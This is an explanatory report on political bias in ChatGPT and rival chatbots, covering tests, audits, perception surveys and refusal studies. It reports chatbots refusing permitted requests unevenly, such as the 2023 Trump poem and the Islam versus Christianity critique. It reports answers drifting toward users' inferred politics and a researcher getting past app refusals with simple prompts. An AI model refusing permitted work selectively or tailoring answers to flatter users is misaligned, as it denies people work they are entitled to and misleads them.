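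But two graders can agree and both be wrong, and despite the 92% agreement, these two judged some answers differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed because one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user asked. The gap between the graders was widest for Llama 4, so a model's measured bias depended partly on which company's model graded it.

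Each company decides what counts as bias and can then train its models to do well on that definition. OpenAI says it built its evaluation to train models as well as to test them. Anthropic acknowledges that very different measures are possible and might give quite different results, and an independent test in 2026 supported this.

### Short answers to open questions

In June 2026, the Washington Post tested the models behind ChatGPT and several other chatbots on contested policy questions designed by researchers. The models had to answer in 30 words, with personalisation off. A reporter noted whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the results for six companies.

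| Company or model | Only left-leaning | Both | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Gab | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Claude | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini | 7% | 93% | 0% |

OpenAI's model gave only one purely right-leaning answer. If that answer makes up 3% of the total, there were about 30 questions, which fits every other percentage in the table. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used the same number in their study of readers' ratings, according to Stanford GSB. A single answer therefore moves a share by more than three percentage points, but no plausible recount would close the gap between OpenAI and Gemini.

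The 30-word limit did not force OpenAI's model to leave out one side, since Gemini fitted both sides into 93% of its answers under the same limit. The test measures which arguments a model puts first when space is short, which matters to people who read only the opening of a longer answer. But ChatGPT normally writes much more than 30 words, so the test probably overstates how one-sided its full answers would be.

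The scoring also counts the positions a model takes without measuring how well supported they are. If the evidence on some of the questions favoured the left-leaning answer, a model could score as biased for being accurate. But the Post chose hot-button issues, and the evidence would have to be lopsided on a great many of them to explain 80% against 3%. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) quotes Sean Westwood's conclusion that the tools do not give "a truly neutral representation of really nuanced policy debates, on average". The Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, so it is an unlikely source of an unfairly hostile result.

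Mediaite misleadingly ranks Grok with Gemini as the most balanced. Grok gave one-sided answers nearly three-quarters of the time, though it split them more evenly between left and right.

The 80% figure does not necessarily contradict the companies' tests. Anthropic's test assigns the model a side and checks whether it argues both sides equally well, while the Post let the model choose which arguments to give. A chatbot can write equally good essays for either party on request and still offer only left-leaning arguments when the user doesn't specify a side. OpenAI's test does penalise one-sided coverage, but it scores severity, so many mild omissions could still produce a low average. It also examined earlier models, allowed longer answers and used OpenAI's own model as the grader. In the PARETO study, whose longer answers are closer to normal use, GPT's default answers also had the widest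 gap in approval between liberals and conservatives.

### The forced midterm choices

Four months after the Post's test, Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 through the API whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), which cites TechCrunch's reporting. This time, the prompt demanded one name and told the model not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". Both models could search the web.

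GPT picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok the Republican in 92%, and the two agreed in fewer than 10% of races. Those percentages leave out refusals. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, went through the data that Convovo released on its main sample of 479 races, with three answers per race from each model. The full counts look like this:

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
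|---|---|---|
| Named the Democrat | 1,082 (75%) | 86 (6%) |
| Named the Republican | 29 (2%) | 952 (66%) |
| Refused | 313 (22%) | 375 (26%) |
| Other | 13 (1%) | 24 (2%) |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

GPT therefore named a Democrat in three quarters of all its answers. That is still a large imbalance, but a forced choice can show the direction of a preference but not its strength. A model that rated every Democrat one point higher out of 100 would name the Democrat every time, as would one that rated every Republican unfit for office. The prompt also contained no information about what the voter wanted, and GPT did not use the district's politics as a substitute. It chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

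The searches were also lopsided. GPT searched more often for positions on health care and abortion, and sometimes searched only for the Democrat. Grok searched for positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, and its results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers. Parikh suspects that both models searched for reasons to justify an existing lean.

To test this, Parikh turned search off for 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT still picked 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined five times. Grok declined in 27 races and chose Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights (the numbers that store what a model learned in training) and that Grok's comes from its searches. The conclusion about GPT is reasonable, because the model still favored Democrats without search. The conclusion about Grok is weaker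 because, as 林 points out, the new test also changed the prompt, which had originally named only the race. Listing the candidates and their parties may have triggered Grok's refusals. In the full set of 479 races under these conditions, Grok refused all three times in 441 races and GPT in only 43.

Grok's requests also included about 1,240 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) that the researchers had not written and could not see, and these may have contained instructions that affected its choices. Grok chose Republicans in this test, but the Post found that slightly more of its answers leaned left than right, so a single test is not a reliable measure of a model's ideology. The tests of OpenAI's models show leans of different sizes, but all those that record a direction show a lean to the left.

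### ChatGPT in people's own accounts

None of these tests shows what ChatGPT tells a particular voter. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's LLM Election Observatory dashboard partly addresses this gap. Its researchers put the same election questions to several chatbots every few days and vary the user's supposed location, party and identity, according to *Q&A* (Abazorius, 2026). Researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) object that such audits usually run through the API and miss how the product adapts to real people.

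For CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Princeton team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Between October 31 and November 3, a browser extension sent questions through each person's own account. Some were about candidates' positions or the effects of tariffs, and others were requests for advice, such as whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living matters most. The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, which let the researchers separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation.

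Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They were not told whether memory was on. The difference between answers with and without memory was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the difference between two answers without memory, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, left for Democrats and right for Republicans.

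This shift is small, equivalent to one answer in ten moving by a full point and the other nine staying the same. A reader would be unlikely to notice it. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and they attribute the slant to what the answers emphasise. Answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to the summary quoted in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026).

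The true effect of personalisation may be larger, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off. But the participants were people willing to install an extension that recorded their chats, and the researchers warn that their preliminary numbers may change. The use of AI judges is less of a concern here than in the companies' tests. If a judge places the political centre too far left, it will misplace the answers with and without memory by about the same amount, so the difference between them will stay about the same. Because the judges may misplace the centre, these results do not establish whether ChatGPT's election answers lean left overall.

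### How 97% and 2 in 576 can both be true

In late October, GPT named the Democrat in 97% of its forced choices. Days later, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 0.3% of its answers to voters. Part of the difference arises because only the 97% figure excludes refusals. With refusals included, GPT named a candidate in 78% of its answers through the API, still more than 200 times ChatGPT's rate.

The two tests may have used different models, since Convovo tested GPT-6.1 Sol and the Princeton questions went to whichever model ChatGPT assigned to each account. This is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because the prompts and the products differed far more.

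Convovo's prompt ruled out a balanced answer, whereas the Princeton questions let ChatGPT describe the candidates' positions on the cost of living and leave the decision to the voter. In Khetan and Khetan's role plays, the models' commitment to a position averaged 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.1 when they answered a plain political question. Their political scores hardly changed from the first stage to the last, so pressing a model seems to make it state the same lean more firmly.

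The answer also depends on whether the question goes to the ChatGPT app or the API. The app refused to answer Convovo's forced question, so the prompt's wording cannot fully explain the results. ChatGPT's own instructions and safeguards seem to stop it from recommending candidates. OpenAI replied to the study that the API does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. The Princeton audit supports this claim for voting recommendations.

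Parikh later got around the refusals in both consumer apps with simple prompts, and the recommendations largely matched those from the API. This was an informal exercise, but it suggests that the refusals hide the model's preference without removing it. Parikh argues that the preference could still affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election or which candidate has the better position on them.

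That is plausible, and the Post's results make it more so, but nobody has yet shown it in ChatGPT itself. The Post tested the underlying models, and Princeton's main findings are about the effect of memory. The evidence suggests that OpenAI's models lean left when they have to choose or be brief, and that ChatGPT almost never turns this lean into advice on how to vote. Researchers have done the least to measure how far ChatGPT's ordinary, full-length answers lean, although this matters most to users.

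### Where the lean comes from

GPT's preference for Democrats persisted without web search, so search cannot be the main source. The more likely sources are the text the model learned from, its later fine-tuning, and the way it adjusts to the person asking.

Training text can produce a political lean. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave small models extra training on either left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media, and the models' Political Compass results generally moved in the same direction as the text. Khetan and Khetan found a hint that this effect persists in modern systems when they tested two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model. The base version, which lacks the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant, scored 25.7 towards the left, and the fine-tuned version scored 26.1. If fine-tuning had created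 the lean, the base version should have scored much lower. However, this result covers only one model family, which is not OpenAI's.

Other evidence suggests that the left lean comes from fine-tuning. In Rozado's 2024 study, base models were near the political centre, while the finished chatbots leaned left. But the base models' answers were often incoherent, and random answers also average out near the centre. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with American opinion polls. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people than the base models were.

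Training a model for accuracy could produce such a shift, even if no one rewards left-wing opinions. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score possible answers during fine-tuning. They trained some only to prefer true statements to false ones, and those models still tended to score left-leaning political statements higher.

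The differences between companies are the best reason to think that the later stages matter. All the large developers train on large amounts of public web text, and their data probably overlaps a good deal. Yet Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers to the Post, while OpenAI's model did so in 17%. Anthropic reports that it rewards Claude in training for traits such as not being identifiable as either conservative or liberal, and that its system prompt makes a substantial difference. The training text probably makes models lean left, and each company's later choices probably determine how much of that lean users see. If so, OpenAI could reduce the lean without retraining from scratch on new data.

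Adaptation to the user, by contrast, has no fixed direction. Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study of chatbots during the 2024 election, in which answers tended to shift when users said something like "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". The size of the shift varied by model. ChatGPT can also draw such facts from memory and custom instructions, even if the user doesn't mention them in the current conversation. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a study of how ChatGPT responds to the politics it infers, warns that people may not know this is happening. The earlier research on sycophancy towards auditors found that the same mechanism can affect tests of political bias.

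Memory adds to any leftward default ChatGPT has when the user is a Democrat and works against it when the user is a Republican. But the average shift is about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, so it could cancel only a very slight leftward default.

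## How users judge ChatGPT's politics

People may call a ChatGPT answer biased because of the text itself, their own politics or their opinion of OpenAI. One reader might notice that an answer on gun control leaves out one side's arguments. Another might object to a fair answer because it includes an argument they dislike, or because they have heard that OpenAI's chief executive gives money to the other party. Researchers can partly separate these causes by hiding which company's model wrote an answer and showing it to people from both parties.

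### What 10,007 Americans saw

In 2025, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall studied how Americans perceive bias when AI models talk about politics. Hall describes the project in *AI's Political Architecture* as the largest independent assessment of the subject. The researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). They also asked respondents what else they would ask a chatbot, and added some of those prompts. One question was whether the United States should impose additional tariffs, and another was whether it should raise the federal minimum wage significantly, according to *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (Shibu, 2025). Others dealt with the death penalty, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. The questions did not hint at the user's own politics.

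According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 people in the United States compared pairs of anonymised answers. Respondents said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and then in which direction the bias ran, as Grimmer described in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. They made 180,126 judgments, or 18 each. The researchers averaged these to give each model a slant score, with negative numbers meaning a slant towards the Democrats.

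Respondents rated nearly all the models as left of centre. On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw almost every model's answer as left-leaning. OpenAI's models together had the strongest perceived slant, four times Google's. Those of xAI, Elon Musk's company, came second. All the estimates fell at least slightly to the left, but the averages for Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were indistinguishable from neutral.

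OpenAI's o3 model scored −0.17. Respondents saw a left slant on 27 topics and none on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and respondents saw no slant on 21 topics, a left slant on six and a right slant on three. If each judgment counted as −1 for a Democratic slant, 0 for none and 1 for a Republican slant, o3 could have scored −0.17 with 35 Democratic verdicts, 18 Republican ones and 47 of no slant in every hundred. Its score does not mean that most readers found most answers biased.

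Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed that the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans saw a larger slant. When the researchers repeated the exercise with the major models available by late summer 2025, all except Gemini scored as noticeably left-leaning, and Musk's Grok scored furthest left. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models for which Hall reports results by party.

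Respondents did not know which company had produced an answer, so feelings about OpenAI and Google cannot explain the gap between the two companies. The respondents' politics cannot explain it either, if a similar mix of people judged both companies' answers. The gap therefore probably reflects something in the answers themselves.

The scale's zero point is less certain, because a more conservative group of respondents would probably have rated every answer further left. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a review of research on biased news, warns that the scientific value of such ratings depends on how representative the raters are. The survey therefore supports the finding that OpenAI's answers looked further left than Google's better than it measures how far either company's answers were from the centre. It also asked people to look for bias in two answers shown side by side, whereas someone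 reading a single answer might not notice what it left out.

### What a request for neutrality changed

The researchers also told the models to be neutral and had people judge the new answers. The death penalty answers show what readers were reacting to. Readers saw an answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba as left-leaning. Its case for abolition was that human life is always valuable, and it left out victims' families and the possibility that executions deter crime. A neutral answer from a Google model included strong arguments for both sides and described the states as still divided.

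When instructed to be neutral, the models used more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". Respondents saw less slant in these answers, rated them higher in quality and were more likely to trust them. Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans, who had seen the most slant to begin with. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

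This is good evidence that readers respond to the text, because the instruction changed only what the models wrote. But the new answers were both more balanced and more hesitant, and the experiment does not show which change mattered. A reader could mistake hesitancy for fairness, since an answer that calls the death penalty a complex issue can still give one side all the better arguments.

Hall also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers rated unslanted than to those rated slanted either way, and concludes that Americans do not, on the whole, want an AI that echoes their politics. But people who like an answer may be less inclined to call it slanted, which could explain part of this pattern. In the PARETO study, where the researchers built the slant into the text, people slightly preferred their own side's case to the balanced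 answer. Readers seem to value neutrality, but probably less than Hall's ratings suggest.

OpenAI responded to the survey that users can customise ChatGPT and that under the Model Spec it should assume an objective point of view. According to Fox Business, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall replied that they had studied how users see the default answers, not what the companies intended. They also argued that OpenAI could not get the same information from ChatGPT's "like" buttons. Someone who dislikes an answer on tariffs may object to its politics or find it unhelpful, and the button records the same thing in both cases. Training a model to produce what each user likes could also create an echo chamber.

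### When an accurate answer looks slanted

Ratings of slant do not measure whether an answer is true. Hall told Harrison that an answer may be factually correct without looking neutral to users, or the reverse. The researchers therefore caution that perceived slant should be only one of several criteria for judging a model's political answers.

The researchers doubt that readers' reactions to plain facts explain the results. Most of the questions concern values, and Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant on many topics. The values argument is convincing for the death penalty but less so for tariffs and the minimum wage. Answers on those two topics usually include predictions about prices or jobs, and some readers may mistake a well-supported prediction for a political argument.

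The agreement between the parties does not settle the question either, because a Democrat can believe a statement and still recognise it as something Democrats tend to say. If respondents understood "slanted towards Democrats" that way, both parties could apply that label to an accurate answer. The researchers planned to test this with questions that have clear factual answers. Hall suggested that people might perceive bias even in the tone of a chatbot that offers to "just tell you facts".

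### The hostile media effect

The hostile media effect makes partisans see even balanced coverage as biased against their own side. Stray raised it as a problem for any standard based on readers' judgments. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* describes the effect as a cognitive bias, not a property of the media. It grows stronger as party loyalties become more extreme, and conversations with like-minded people can amplify it. Suppose ChatGPT gives a supporter and an opponent of gun control the same balanced answer. The supporter notices the paragraph on the right to bear arms and the opponent notices the one on shootings, so each concludes that ChatGPT is on the other side.

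Suppose an impartial reader would rate an answer's slant as *t*, with negative numbers for left, and that the effect, for simplicity, has the same size *h* in both parties. In a survey, Republicans would then report *t* − *h* and Democrats *t* + *h*. If the answer is neutral and *h* is 0.05, Republicans would report −0.05 and Democrats +0.05, so the two parties would disagree about the direction of the slant. If the answer leans left by 0.15, Republicans would report −0.20 and Democrats −0.10, so both would see a left slant, but Republicans would see a larger one.

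The survey results look like the second case. Democrats reported a left-wing slant for most companies, whereas a hostile media effect combined with neutral answers would have led them to report a right-wing one. The effect may still explain some or all of the gap between the parties' ratings. It could matter most for Google, whose answers Republicans saw as left-leaning although respondents overall rated them close to neutral.

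Another, simpler explanation for the difference between the parties is that Democrats may find left-leaning arguments so familiar that they don't notice them as arguments. The survey is poorly suited to telling these explanations apart because so few of the answers leaned right. One that did was Amazon's Nova model's answer on the death penalty. Comparing how Democrats and Republicans rated many right-leaning answers would show whether Democrats are as quick as Republicans to see slant that goes against them.

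Nobody seems to have run the standard test of having partisans on both sides read the same balanced chatbot answer and say whom it favours. The PARETO study came close. Liberals and conservatives gave its balanced answers almost identical approval, but people can approve of an answer without finding it neutral. Other experiments test parts of the idea.

*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) examined whether the effect comes from the text or the reader by using language models to remove biased wording from partisan news and measuring how people on the other side received it. The edits made these readers more receptive, which suggests that wording is at least part of the cause and that readers were not only projecting their political identity onto the articles. The models overestimated how well their edits would work, so a company could not safely rely on a model to predict how partisans will react.

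In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked with chatbots that represented their own political group or the opposing one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue. Afterwards, most people correctly identified whether the chatbot had agreed with them. They missed disagreement more often than agreement, especially when the chatbot was on their own side. This is the opposite of what would be expected if people tended to see the chatbots as hostile. The researchers suggest that the chatbots' respectful tone made the disagreement seem milder. ChatGPT is usually polite too, so people it disagrees with may miss some of its slant. However, the experiment asked about agreement, and a person can agree with a chatbot and still think it is biased.

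Users' expectations also affect how biased ChatGPT seems to them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that a short warning that ChatGPT was biased against a person's party made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to perceive that bias, though the model and its instructions stayed the same. A company that removed political slant from ChatGPT's answers would therefore not necessarily stop users from suspecting bias.

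### What polls can say about the public

No recent representative poll seems to have asked Americans whether they think ChatGPT is biased to the left or right. The nearest evidence comes from about a quarter of the 2,144 participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, those who saw no warning. These participants talked with ChatGPT in December 2025 and early January 2026 about an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists, such as whether rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. They then rated ChatGPT's bias on a five-point scale from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing.

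ChatGPT had just contradicted the participants for three rounds, which might, if anything, have made them more suspicious of it than other people are. Most still had no strong opinion about its politics. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that it was biased against their own party, which fits the pattern in the 2025 survey. But the participants came from an online panel with quotas for party, age and sex, not from a random sample. The published comparison also leaves out everyone who answered "don't know", so it doesn't show how many people have no view.

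Many people probably judge ChatGPT's politics with little experience of using it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of US adults use chatbots. Hall and colleagues estimated in 2025 that one American in five was asking ChatGPT about politics. If so, most Americans at that time could judge its politics only from examples other people had shared or from what they had heard about the company.

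Polls on related questions show little difference between the parties. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 survey of 1,000 people, found that 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents would not be comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for. The four-point gap between Republicans and Democrats is too small to mean much in a sample of this size. If a belief that chatbots lean left were the main source of discomfort, Republicans should have been clearly more uncomfortable than Democrats. Age mattered far more than party, with 48% of people aged 30 to 49 comfortable with the idea, compared with 22% of those aged 65 and over.

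In October 2025 interviews by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, chatbot users generally trusted chatbots and distrusted the news media. MRC Free Speech America (2026), part of a conservative group that campaigns against media bias, cites these interviews and argues that users may not recognise the slant in what they read. This would fit with the 2025 survey, whose respondents saw slant when the researchers asked them to look for it. But the interviewees may instead have seen a slant and considered it minor, or used chatbots mostly for things unrelated to politics.

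### Judging the company instead of the answer

People who publicly accuse ChatGPT of bias often make claims about both its answers and the people who make it. Donald Trump has frequently called AI "woke", meaning socially progressive, and the White House's neutrality order of July 2025 is titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Musk has blamed "woke" training data. Fox News has reported complaints that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude favour left-leaning news sources, and quotes David Bozell, president of the Media Research Center, on "the next phase of media bias".

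Tests that find a left lean in OpenAI's models support the part of this accusation that concerns the text, but they do not show that OpenAI wanted the lean. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* also points out that the executive order's broad definition of ideological bias covers concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Critics who adopt this definition could object to an answer for discussing these ideas, even if it presents them evenly.

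Complaints from the left are more often about money and power. QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, began in early 2026. DiGiuseppe and Robison attribute it to anger among left-wing organisers at the growing political donations of AI companies and their executives. People can join such a boycott because they do not want their subscription to benefit those who fund their opponents, even if they have no complaint about what ChatGPT writes. The donations are a poor guide to the politics of ChatGPT's answers, which tests have found to lean left.

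Republicans and Democrats can both find grounds for suspicion in the political record of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He once compared Trump to Hitler and gave $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. He later gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and criticised the Democratic Party's economic ideas. DiGiuseppe and Robison could therefore present Altman as an opponent to supporters of either party, using only true statements and genuine photographs.

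Many liberals fear that companies on good terms with the Trump administration will make their chatbots more conservative. Brookings looked for such a change in late 2025 by giving seven chatbots two political quizzes and comparing the results with Rozado's from 2024. ChatGPT and the other mainstream chatbots, except Grok, had not moved meaningfully to the right. Grok moved right on only one quiz, and the other still placed it on the left. A large shift in ChatGPT would probably have shown up even on quizzes, but the tests came before QuitGPT, so they cannot rule out a later change.

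Grok is also an example of how a company's reputation can mislead people about its product. In both rounds of the survey, readers who did not know whose answers they were reading placed Grok on the left, though anyone who judged it by Musk's politics in 2025 would have expected conservative answers.

Perceived slant cannot easily explain how opinions of the companies have changed. Republicans see more left-wing slant in chatbots' answers than Democrats do, yet 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats, in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of company reputations (Axios, 2026). The two parties had rated AI companies about equally in 2024, according to The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper adds that Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of these companies, which seems too strong when more than a third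 of Democrats have grown more positive about AI itself.

Axios suggests that Trump's support for the industry may have reassured some Republicans, and also points to fears about work. 40% of Democrats expected AI to harm their careers and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans, and the fear was most common among the youngest adults, who lean left. A Democrat may therefore distrust OpenAI because they worry about losing a job, and have no opinion about how ChatGPT answers questions on abortion or gun control.

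## Unequal willingness to praise or criticise politicians

Many of the early complaints about ChatGPT's politics concerned requests it refused. Refusals need separate tests, because a chatbot could describe both parties' tax plans fairly and still decline to write a flattering poem about one party's leader. To show that a refusal is asymmetric, a tester has to choose comparable politicians and find out how the chatbot usually responds to the same request about each one.

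### How to test for asymmetric refusal

Paired prompts are the basic way to test for this bias, but politicians are hard to match. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) pairs Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, both two-term presidents. But Obama is alive and Reagan is dead, so a model that was more careful about living people would treat them differently without favouring a party. A difference in sex can also mislead. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) found more refusals when a man was joking about a woman than when a woman was joking about a man. A tester who paired a female Democrat with a male Republican might therefore mistake caution about mocking women for protection of Democrats. Using many pairs makes it less likely that one such difference will decide the result.

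Refusals to praise, criticise and satirise politicians need separate counts because a combined refusal rate would hide how ChatGPT treats each politician. If it declines both to praise and to criticise a politician, it is avoiding that person. If it declines only the praise, it is treating them unfavourably, and if it declines only the criticism, it is protecting them. Satire needs its own count because it can contain insults or imagined violence that a safety filter would block whoever the target was.

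The tester also has to repeat each request. Suppose ChatGPT refuses to write a poem praising politician X 30% of the time and politician Y 30% of the time, with each attempt independent. There is no bias, but a user who tries each name once has a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) of seeing a refusal for X and a poem for Y. The table compares this with a chatbot that is biased against X.

| Result of trying each name once | No bias (refusal rate 30% for both) | Bias (60% for X, 20% for Y) |
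|---|---|---|
| Refuses X, writes about Y | 21% | 48% |
| Refuses Y, writes about X | 21% | 8% |
| Writes both | 49% | 32% |
| Refuses both | 9% | 12% |

If 1,000 people tried the unbiased chatbot, about 210 would get a screenshot that seemed to prove bias against X, and another 210 would get one for Y. The other 580 would see no apparent bias. The screenshot against X is only 2.3 times as likely to come from the biased chatbot as from the unbiased one, so it is weak evidence, and it is weaker still because people share the striking results. Someone who tried the biased chatbot once would also miss its bias more than half the time. With 50 attempts per name, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than 18 percentage points between two names with the same 30% rate, so a gap of 40 points would be convincing.

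Real refusals can be more consistent than this example assumes. In *GPT-4 aligns with the New Liberal Party*, King gave a political quiz to five chatbot versions in April 2023. Google's Bard refused to say whether same-sex marriage should be legal, then answered "Yes" the next day. Two older versions of ChatGPT still refused the same questions two days later. A tester can only find out whether a refusal will persist by asking again.

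The result may also depend on who is asking, so contradictory screenshots from two users could both be genuine. *ChatGPT Doesn’t Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that ChatGPT seemed to infer users' politics, even from the American football team they supported, and tended to refuse requests for political positions those users would probably dislike. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model refused to answer the same question more often when the user's biography suggested they were conservative. Its refusal rate varied by 13 points across ideologies and by 17 across racial groups.

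### The Trump and Biden poems

In early February 2023, a Twitter user posted ChatGPT's replies to two requests for poems. ChatGPT declined to write about Donald Trump's positive attributes, saying it was not programmed to produce content that was "partisan, biased or political in nature", according to *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*, a USA Today report. It then granted the same request for Joe Biden, calling him "a leader with a heart so true". Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump* reported that the tweet had 29 million views. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later cut ties with it, called the matter "a serious concern".

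Other people got the same result. In The College Fix's *ChatGPT refuses to write poem admiring Trump, produces poem praising Biden*, the chatbot replied that it could not write a poem admiring or criticising any political figure, but less than a minute later it wrote five stanzas admiring Biden. Brechter, in *Biased AI?*, repeated the test and tried other names, but could not work out whom ChatGPT considered too "divisive or controversial". Brookings' *The politics of AI* confirmed the difference in mid-April with a prompt for a poem about each president that didn't specify praise.

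These repetitions make luck an unlikely explanation. The published cases are a biased sample, because people who received both poems had little reason to write about it. But Brookings was checking someone else's claim and would probably have reported a failure to reproduce it.

Semafor distinguishes two accusations by conservative critics, that OpenAI employees had deliberately made ChatGPT refuse certain political subjects and that they had programmed its other answers to lean left. People at OpenAI told Semafor that researchers there had already noticed a category of "refusals" that should have been answers, and were struggling to explain them. Semafor also learned that OpenAI had never created a rule or trained ChatGPT specifically to avoid discussing Trump.

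Semafor suggested that the refusal might be an accidental result of training. Human trainers would have marked down incendiary replies on any subject, and the internet contains so much abuse surrounding Trump that the model may have learned to treat his name itself as a sign of incendiary content. This is only a hypothesis, and the people who denied that any rule existed are unnamed and apparently work at the company suspected of having one.

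Sam Altman responded that OpenAI was trying to make the default settings more neutral, and that this was "harder than it sounds". When Brookings tried again in early May, ChatGPT wrote the poem about Trump. Brookings gives no reason for the change, and OpenAI may have corrected the general problem or only its most embarrassing example.

Brookings also found a subtler difference when it asked ChatGPT separately whether Biden and Trump were good presidents. Both replies began with a statement of neutrality, but ChatGPT then listed several of Biden's "notable accomplishments" and none of Trump's. Counting only refusals would have missed this difference.

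### Limericks and insults

*Is Chat Gpt Biased Against Conservatives?* (McGee, 2023) was one of the first attempts to go beyond single examples. McGee had ChatGPT write 80 limericks about 14 public figures and judged whether each was positive, negative or neutral. The prompt named the person without asking for praise or mockery. All ten limericks about Trump were negative and all ten about Biden were positive. If the three ratings were equally likely, as McGee assumed, the chance of ten negative limericks in a row would be about 1 in 59,000.

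The contrast between Trump and Biden was therefore real, but the study is much weaker evidence about conservatives and liberals in general. *ChatGPT Hobbyists*, a critique of McGee's work, points out that the liberals were mostly politicians, while the conservatives were mostly pundits and entertainers. McGee was also the only judge of the limericks, although he published them all so that readers could check. Some results did not follow party lines. All five limericks about Greg Gutfeld, a television host on McGee's conservative list, were positive, and those about Biden's son Hunter were mostly negative. The limericks may have reflected the general tone of what people had written about each person, with party having only an indirect effect.

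The limericks also bear on the explanation in Semafor. ChatGPT wrote ten unflattering verses about Trump in the same month that it was refusing to praise him, so it had not simply learned to avoid him. Hostile training text could still account for both results by making the model more likely to write unflattering verse than flattering verse, but "caution" would then be too mild a word for what it had learned.

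In 2026, Phan and colleagues ran a broader test of the same kind, requesting positive and negative writing about paired subjects, including politicians, religions and policies. A judge model scored how evenly each model treated the two sides and how helpful its replies were. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for even treatment and 76.3% for helpfulness. The most even-handed commercial model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, though the researchers report that other judges ranked the models in the same order. The scores cover much more than politicians and do not show which side the models treated worse.

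One of their examples resembles the poems of 2023. GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity when asked. When asked for the same about Islam, it offered a narrower critique and refused to write a blanket attack on that "or any religion", a rule that would also have ruled out its reply about Christianity.

Rozado (2023), in *Danger in the Machine*, tested a different part of the system, the moderation classifier OpenAI used to detect hateful text. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to produce 6,764 insults, then applied all of them to each group. Because the insults were otherwise identical, any difference in scores had to come from the group's name.

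The classifier was more likely to label an insult hateful if it was about Democrats rather than Republicans, or liberals rather than conservatives. The party labels accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in scores, compared with 7.8% for the difference between men and women. Insults about disabled people and Black people scored highest, while those about wealthy people scored lowest, just below those about Republicans.

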